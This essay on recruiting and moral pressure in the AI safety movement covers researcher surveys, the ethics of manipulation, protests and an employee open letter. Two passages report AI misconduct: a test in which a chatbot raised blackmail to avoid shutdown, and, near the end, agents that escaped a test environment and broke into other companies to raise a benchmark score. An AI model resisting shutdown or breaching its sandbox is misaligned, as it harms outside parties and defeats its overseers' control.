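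One reader thought the list of mistakes fell into two halves, "each complaining about the other". In one half, people wanted the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop calling for a pause. In the other, they wanted it to think more independently, keep its distance from AI companies and do more on policy. The reader guessed that some of these complaints were aimed at the people making the others, but acknowledged that the two sets of views weren't strictly opposed. Someone could want both less jargon and more distance from companies, for example.

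The reader's guess helps explain why a bad impression is hard for insiders to repair. An advocate who hears that AI safety puts people off can assume the other half is responsible. All 17 interviewees were insiders, so the interviews can't show which half is right.

### Who was least worried

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed people outside the movement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms from both machine learning and AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements.

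Respondents who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned about AI risk. Scalable oversight, for example, means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were also more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.

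That relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers to that statement. Only 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, about 26 people if everyone answered, so the 15% is about four of them. The survey also included a few professional safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work, who learn these terms in their jobs and chose those jobs because they worry about AI. The table gives average agreement by profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

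| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

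Even ten or so people with such different answers can create a correlation in a sample of 111. The correlation Field reports appears to cover the whole sample, so it's unclear how much of it would remain among academics and engineers alone.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Skepticism could also be the cause, since people who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* finds a similar pattern in a larger 2022 survey, in which researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more worried. The cause is unclear there too, because worry makes people think about a subject.

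Neither explanation involves recruiters, and the survey can't show that recruiting caused the distance. Field didn't ask whether anyone had approached the respondents, how the approach had gone or what they had believed beforehand. The pattern counts slightly against blaming recruiters. People who have sat through a recruiter's pitch are more likely to have heard the jargon, so if pitches commonly turned people against the cause, some of the most skeptical respondents should have known the terms well. But this is weak evidence, because someone who walks away after two minutes may not hear the terms. Many researchers may never have had contact with a recruiter. Only 39% of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had heard of AI alignment.

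Unfamiliar terms may also hide agreement. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term describes. A recruiter who left the term out might have got on well with these respondents.

Field also had respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, which included an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed. Some explained why in writing, and most of the published replies were about evidence. One wrote that the reading extrapolated "naively" from a few data points. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", an objection to the tone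 as well as the argument. Reading for less than five minutes is a poor test of whether learning the literature changes minds, but these readers evidently had objections of their own.

### Signs of recovery

Most of Field's respondents weren't hostile to AI safety. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17% thought safety work often wastes time. Nine in ten of those invited didn't answer, and people who dislike AI safety may have been less likely to, but the results give no sign that recruiters had turned the field against the whole subject.

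Student applications are better evidence. Celia Ford reported in Transformer that applications to the MATS training program rose twentyfold over three years, or by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If a bad reputation was keeping some students away, growth in other applicants more than made up for them.

The rise doesn't show that people who had been put off changed their minds, because most applicants were probably new to the subject. Applicants also had other reasons to apply, since AI had become far more capable and safety now offered paid training and jobs. An accurate measure of recovery would count people who once refused and later applied, but MATS's total doesn't distinguish them from other applicants.

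Growth can also create new bad impressions. Ford reports that the recent arrival of eager trainees in mechanistic interpretability frustrated researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers complained that the trainees "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. They were objecting to people entering their subject without reading their papers, one of the older complaints about LessWrong, rather than to moral pressure.

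The movement's habits also gave outsiders few chances to change their minds. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Ford that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who now ran the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Both had sensible reasons, but a skeptical professor who never meets safety researchers at work or reviews their papers has only the old impression to go on. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* still blamed insularity, this time for keeping out the general public.

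The subject has nevertheless entered ordinary teaching. Slides from a fall 2025 course at UC San Diego note that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, are on both sides of the argument about extinction. A student presented the case for worry, and the rest of the class discussed whether they agreed. The slides use the critics' nickname, calling that case "AI Doomer arguments", but the students could judge the arguments without anyone trying to recruit them.

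Krueger attributes most of the change to the technology. He says large language models finally showed the AI community that the problems safety researchers had described for over a decade were real. He also says some people now dismiss talk of extinction as corporate hype, and he replies that AI safety is older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who no longer think advocates are proselytizing may now suspect them of promoting AI companies.

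### Separating recruiting from doubt

Some researchers avoid AI safety because recruiters put them off, and others because they think the risk is small. To tell how much each reason matters, a study would have to measure the two attitudes separately. It could ask a random sample of machine learning researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they trust the people who warn about it. It would also ask whether an advocate had ever approached them and, if so, who it was, what the advocate wanted and how the conversation felt.

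The researchers would need to record people's opinions before a recruiter contacts them and again a year or so afterwards, along with those of similar people whom nobody approached. One survey wouldn't be enough. If people with bad memories of recruiters also give low estimates of the risk, the recruiters may have made them more skeptical, or they may remember the recruiters badly because they were already skeptical. Comparing only people who give the same estimate today wouldn't solve this, because it would hide any effect the recruiters had on the estimate.

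An experiment would give stronger evidence. Advocates could present the same argument to two randomly assigned groups of researchers, asking one for its opinion and urging the other to change its work. Recruiters already use both approaches. A third group would hear nothing. If only the urging lowered trust, the manner would be to blame, but if both approaches lowered it equally, the argument itself would be a more likely cause. The follow-up should also record behavior, such as whether professors agreed to supervise a safety project or told students to avoid one. Conferences could study reviewers more easily, by comparing the scores of technically similar papers that do and don't mention extinction.

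The number of participants needed may explain why nobody has done this. To detect a fall in trust from 50% to 40% of researchers at the usual significance level and power, each group would need about 385 people, or 1,155 in all. At Field's response rate of about 10%, that means inviting more than 11,000 researchers. Those who had already decided to ignore anything about AI safety would be the hardest to include.

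## Whether moral urgency is a fair way to recruit scientists

An experiment could show whether researchers trust advocates less after someone urges them to change their work, but not whether the urging was fair. A recruiter might persuade people unfairly or put them off by telling the truth. Fairness depends on how an appeal affects the listener's judgment and freedom, a question philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with medicine, advertising and politics.

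### Persuasion, pressure and manipulation

Moral persuasion gives people reasons to think something is right or wrong and leaves them to weigh those reasons. Moral pressure attaches a penalty to saying no, such as a friend's disapproval or the loss of a place in a group. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and groups competing definitions roughly into three kinds. Some philosophers think a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning, some think he tricks the target into a faulty belief or feeling, and some count any pressure short of force as manipulation.

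Each definition gets some cases wrong. People usually notice when they are being nagged or guilt-tripped, so a definition that requires escaping their attention leaves those cases out. Requiring a trick leaves out some peer pressure. A definition that includes every appeal to feeling would make it wrong to ask someone how they would like to be treated that way.

Guilt is the form of pressure that matters most in recruiting for AI safety. A guilt trip counts as trickery if it makes someone feel excessive or misplaced guilt. But according to the encyclopedia, making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation. An advocate and an engineer could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether the advocate had manipulated the engineer, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some guilt is fitting if capabilities work might kill everyone,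 but if it won't, the advocate has made a blameless person feel guilty.

Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Claudia Mills thinks a manipulator knows that his reasons are bad, so a recruiter who believes what he says wouldn't be one. Michael Klenk thinks it is enough not to care whether a method shows people real reasons, and a sincere person can easily be careless in that way. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to stay switched on. The video flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, it reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", which he based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. Spartz may have thought murder was the more important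 finding, but choosing words only by how many people click would still be manipulative on Klenk's view, because it ignores whether the words help anyone think.

Pressure can also be wrong when nobody is deceived. In an example from medical ethics, a physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. A student could join a research project for the same reason.

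Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one common view, the manipulation still counts against him, but saving lives outweighs it. An advocate who expects extinction soon could offer the same justification. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb, while the advocate is making a prediction, and even the interrogator should prefer an honest method if one would work. Recruiters have honest methods that work, since Vael Gates and Marius Hobbhahn used them to get researchers to listen.

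The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This suits recruiting, since a recruiter can't easily act on the advice "don't manipulate" but can stop withholding a funder's name.

### How much morality can ask

Some of the disagreement is about how much anyone may ask of another person. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thought it made no difference if the child was thousands of miles away or if other people were doing nothing to help. He concluded that people in rich countries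 ought to be working full time to relieve suffering such as the famine then killing refugees from East Bengal.

Much of effective altruism's moral urgency resembles this argument. If a researcher could make extinction less likely by changing topic, then on Singer's principle, a more enjoyable project or a better-known conference would be a poor reason not to. It wouldn't be an excuse that others were doing nothing. However, Singer allowed that help already given matters, because it changes how much more is needed. A researcher could fairly ask whether a safety problem that hundreds of people are studying needs another person.

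Singer also had much firmer facts than a recruiter does. He reported that keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million and that donors had given about £65 million, so more money would clearly help. Nobody can put comparable figures on the danger from AI or on how much one researcher would reduce it by changing topics. Singer's principle is that people should prevent a harm when they can, but it doesn't establish whether changing topics would prevent one.

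Singer answered the objection that people who hear very demanding moral rules may give up on morality altogether. He thought this unlikely and, with famine at stake, a risk worth taking. But he pointed out that the objection applied only to what we should require of others, "and not to what we ourselves ought to do". A recruiter can therefore accept a demanding duty and still doubt that it is wise to press it on a 20-year-old.

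The English philosopher Bernard Williams attacked moral theories that make such demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), much of his work tried to explain how moral thinking can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. One of his examples, retold for students in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that another candidate would pursue the research with more zeal.

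A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job. Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains as holding us responsible for what other people do. He also thought George would lose his integrity if he treated his own convictions as just one more item to add up.

People in AI make the older chemist's argument when they take a job at a company they consider dangerous, saying that somebody less careful would otherwise have it. Williams's reply helps recruiters because it gives a worried engineer a reason to leave even if someone else would fill the job within a month. But it also counts against recruiters who treat a career as a resource to allocate. Crystal Lin, who gave up running the effective altruism club in Toronto because of how instrumental she felt, had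 a complaint similar to Williams's. George's commitment is to avoid taking part in harm, though, so his example doesn't show that someone who loves building larger models may ignore whether they are dangerous.

### The case for speaking urgently

An advocate who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about noisy data is misleading the listener. When the listener later learns what the advocate fears, the earlier conversation will look like a trick. Marcia Baron, one of the philosophers in the encyclopedia, treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice is saying too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. By that standard, an advocate can wrong researchers by being too polite to warn them.

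An emotional warning can be fair. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs aren't obviously manipulative, even if the smoker learns nothing new from them, because fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars, airports and Ubers that he thinks we might all die. He told an audience in Berkeley that people usually want to hear more. Most of them can walk away if they don't, though this is harder for an Uber driver.

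Scientists have long made moral appeals to one another. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues at Los Alamos the real reason, so his departure couldn't persuade any of them. In his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, he asked scientists to remember their responsibility to humanity and supported the physicist Hans Bethe's call to stop all work on new nuclear weapons. He also suggested a voluntary oath, like the one doctors take, which he thought would be especially valuable to young scientists.

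On 4 March 1969, students and faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped research for a day to hold talks and discussions about the misuse of science. Faculty members who had formed the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted to turn research away from weapons and toward environmental and social problems. MIT did a great deal of military research, so the organizers were criticizing their own institution's work.

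Moral appeals, then, have some place in science. But nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could kill people. Rotblat and the MIT organizers were arguing about whether scientists should help make something with a known use. AI researchers mostly want to build something useful, and the argument is about whether it could also be deadly. A closer parallel to the nuclear case is the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", in which nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on how it could use AI. The uses at issue were domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Those employees also didn't need to convince anyone that an autonomous weapon is dangerous.

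### The case against

Critics therefore dispute the danger first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Most of Severin Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, but imminent extinction is a much stronger claim. A recruiter who speaks as if the field had accepted it is overstating the case.

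Guilt is also a poor guide to what to do next. People who feel guilty want the feeling to stop, and they can stop it without finding out whether the argument is sound, either by applying for a safety fellowship or by deciding that the person who upset them is a crank. The tactics the encyclopedia calls manipulative include making someone feel bad about themselves and then presenting one choice as the way to feel better.

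Recruiters also benefit when they persuade researchers. An organizer may need recruits to justify a grant, and a nonprofit director may need the public to care about the problem the nonprofit studies. These interests don't make anyone insincere, and engineers at AI companies have much more money at stake in believing that AI is safe. But listeners normally take a speaker's interests into account, and they can do that only if they know about them.

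Students are especially exposed because the person making the moral case may also choose who gets the internship, the flight or the reference, so disagreeing can feel risky. Dependence can also push students away from safety. A doctoral student who wants to study it may hide that from a professor who laughs at the subject, so professors should be careful too.

Even good arguments can go on too long. The encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This probably isn't manipulation, but it still goes too far in trying to influence someone. Some researchers who complain of proselytizing may be objecting only to this kind of persistence.

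### Five conditions

The arguments for and against urgency support much the same rules for recruiting. Advocates who defend urgency as honesty should be as honest about their doubts and interests as they are about their fears. They also say they want people who will think well about a hard problem, and people who join out of guilt or for money are less likely to do that.

| Condition | Why an advocate should accept it | What a critic wants it to prevent | How to check |
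|---|---|---|---|
| Say how uncertain you are | Honesty covers doubts as well as fears | Treating a disputed claim as settled | Ask for the speaker's estimate and the best objection to it |
| Say what you want and who pays you | A hidden aim looks like a trick later | Interests that the listener can't allow for | Ask whether people knew both before they agreed to talk |
| Let people refuse without losing anything | Frightened allies reason badly | Guilt and social pressure replacing judgment | Find out what happened to the last few people who said no |
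| Don't tie money to agreement | Paid agreement says nothing about the argument | Buying converts | See whether skeptics get the same pay, places and prizes |
| Take more care with people who depend on you | A dependent person's yes may not be sincere | Agreement from people who can't afford to refuse | See whether the person persuading also grades, hires or funds |

Under the condition about money, a donor may pay people to work on a subject. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for online video makers, requires 60% of the fellows' content in that period to be about AI's effects on society, which can include job losses as well as catastrophe. So the program pays fellows to cover a subject more than to reach a conclusion about it. If a fellow made a video arguing that extinction is very unlikely and was invited back, that would be good evidence that the money doesn't depend on the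 conclusion.

An advocate could meet all five conditions and still be wrong about AI. The conditions also allow alarming appeals. It would be fair to say, "I think there's a 30% chance that we all die, I could easily be wrong, and here is who funds me."

Limits on moral pressure should apply even to recruiters who feel certain, because almost all recruiters do. Someone who expects extinction within a few years may object that there isn't time to be so scrupulous, but an accelerationist who believes that every month of delay causes millions of deaths could use the same excuse to shame people out of safety research.

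### A poster and a retreat

Hobbhahn's poster at a doctoral symposium was clearly a fair way to recruit. It named the subject and invited questions, and nobody lost anything by walking past. He was a fellow student with no job or grant to award. However, he usually didn't mention extinction until later in the conversation, which was less fair.

Retreats are harder to run fairly, even when the hosts are kind and announce the subject beforehand. A student who has accepted a free flight and a bed can't easily leave after the first evening, and the only people to talk to are the hosts and other guests. Skeptics and believers get the same meals, but if hosts later invite only the believers to conferences, as the former Columbia president did with his own course members, guests have an incentive to agree. Organizers could address much of this by paying the fare home at any time, inviting a well-informed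 skeptic to speak, and having someone who wasn't at the retreat choose who goes to the next event.

### At the company's door

Protesters state their aims openly, and they have no grants or grades to give an engineer who is walking into work. They also have little power compared with the companies they oppose, so it is reasonable to let them be noisier than a professor. Placards leave little room for uncertainty. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race brought somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office. One sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", and another expressed the hope that the companies' chips would shatter. Some of the movement's demands are careful, though. Transformer gives the example of a demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does.

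Michael Trazzi, who organized the march, had spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, one of a handful of activists fasting against superintelligence in Britain, India and the Bay Area. He told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that pressure takes "coming every day, by actually being annoying". A hunger strike makes the listener feel responsible for a stranger's health, which is close to what the encyclopedia calls emotional blackmail. The tactic is easier to defend when it targets executives who can change a company's policy than when it targets a junior engineer who can only feel bad about it.

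Most protests were much milder, and PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Its US director, Holly Elmore, has said that her protests are often tiny because people who understand the problem "tend to not like protesting". Some protesters want to break the law peacefully, as suffragettes and civil rights campaigners did. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, says that radical members can draw attention to a cause but can also discredit the whole cause, particularly if they turn violent.

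In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into the company's headquarters, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days they arrested two more people over a shooting at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with him.

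The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over a couple of years. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Some industry insiders, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

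The attack doesn't show that warnings about extinction cause violence. Thirty-four messages in a public chat show an interest, but they don't show that anyone gave instructions. As Transformer's writer points out, decades of talk about the destruction of the planet haven't produced many attacks on oil executives. But Lehane's complaint is partly justified when it concerns advocates who call AI workers evil, as Geoffrey Miller had urged them to. Someone who tells a large audience that a few named people are about to kill every child on Earth can expect a few listeners to think about stopping those people by force. Speakers lose very little by saying plainly how uncertain the danger is and that violence is wrong.

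Threats also take away the freedom that makes an appeal fair, because people can't calmly consider an argument about their job while wondering whether someone has their address. The peaceful protesters weren't to blame for the threats, but they protested at the same offices. Nobody seems to have measured whether employees now associate AI safety with the lockdown.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all at companies that build the most advanced models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

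*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces most of the letter's text. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and explains that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder pointed out that this is a request for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. The request is much weaker than the 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the 2025 statement, including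 Nobel laureates and religious leaders.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the employees' list, made on the first day. It includes 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. At least three people on the list, John Schulman, Samuel Bowman and Joe Carlsmith, had produced readings that Gates and Collin Burns tested on researchers in 2022. Bowman and Carlsmith worked at Anthropic by the time of the list.

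Seventy signatories added comments, and many expressed doubts. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought that trying to pace AI without proper care "could do more harm than good", but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one because he distrusted what governments might do with the technology. Others were as blunt as protesters. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that building systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely.

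The letter states its uncertainty in a nearly exemplary way, partly because its request was modest enough for people with very different fears to support. Its aim was public and nobody was paid to sign, although people who work at AI companies have money at stake. If rules slowed every company equally, the current leaders might keep their lead. Krisciunas mentioned his opposition to regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, in a statement that thezvi also reproduced. Employees risk little by signing a letter their company has endorsed, so the signatures are weaker evidence of courage than they would have been in 2022.

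Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, were anonymous. Anonymity made it easier to sign without consequences, but people who didn't sign had no equivalent protection. At Google and Meta, where only a few hundred signed out of very large workforces, nobody would notice a missing name. On a small team at Anthropic, whose chief executive and several founders had signed, colleagues might notice.

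### When the appeal comes from a colleague

An appeal from a colleague has some advantages. Colleagues know what the work involves, so they are less likely to accuse someone who improves X-ray software of ending the world. They can't be dismissed as outsiders, and what they propose usually affects them too. A slowdown would affect Scholz's job as well as those of the people he hoped to influence. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that once people at all the companies, in the United States and China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down, they could begin to coordinate. This uses peer opinion as information, which an outsider couldn't have supplied.

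But colleagues can also put more pressure on someone than strangers can, because a colleague's disapproval can last for years and a manager's can affect pay. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher in the encyclopedia, thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it breaks the terms of the particular relationship. If so, a colleague who uses friendship to get a signature does something worse than a stranger who shouts. An appeal from a colleague is fairer if the colleague has no authority over the listener and accepts a refusal, and less fair if the colleague's opinion decides who gets the next project. In a laboratory where most people are already worried, the few who aren't may be the ones who need protection from pressure.

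People who resign can't use office friendships in quite the same way, and they have already made the sacrifice they ask of others. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back shares that former employees had already earned. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about AI. He has since said that many people in AI safety may be too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them, which is also a reason for outsiders to keep making appeals.

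People who resign on moral grounds don't all do so for the same reason. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. He objected to how one company behaved, not to building advanced AI. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can escape human control. Jacob Coxon, who was on the "Pacing the Frontier" list as an Anthropic employee in July 2026, had quit by September. He phrased his appeal to researchers at the companies as a question and left them to answer it. He could no longer affect their careers and, unlike Joseph Rotblat when he left the Manhattan Project in 1944, was free to tell them why he had left.

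### After the July break-in

Some doubts about the danger became harder to maintain in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the break-in as a reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier". In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the recent behavior of AI systems "a warning shot to us all" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

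In 2022, many of the researchers Gates interviewed doubted that an AI would do harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal, or expected testing to catch the problem. The agents had an ordinary goal, a better score, and took harmful steps nobody had asked for to reach it. The failure did show up during a test, but only after it had spread to other companies' computers. Advocates can now explain the worry without a thought experiment about paperclips, and researchers who call the whole idea science fiction have to account for what the agents did.

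The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction. People found the agents and OpenAI moved to contain them, and nobody has shown that more capable systems would be impossible to stop. Reasonable people can also draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose such an incident is three times as likely if AI will eventually escape control as if it won't. Someone who thought loss of control was 2% likely should then raise that to about 6%, and someone who thought it was 50% likely should raise it to 75%. The gap between them grows from 48 to 69 percentage points. The factor of three is invented, and a skeptic might choose a smaller one because careless testing could cause break-ins whether or not AI will eventually escape control.

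The event also does not settle what any one researcher should do. It is as uncertain as it was in 2022 whether someone else would do the same work, and whether a safer company would do it better. So the incidents strengthened the case for asking researchers to take loss of control seriously much more than the case for blaming them. Recruiters also had less need for pressure, because they could describe what had happened and let people draw their own conclusions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude, signed the letter. He wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI "might be dangerous for society" and cited the job he was still doing as part of his explanation.
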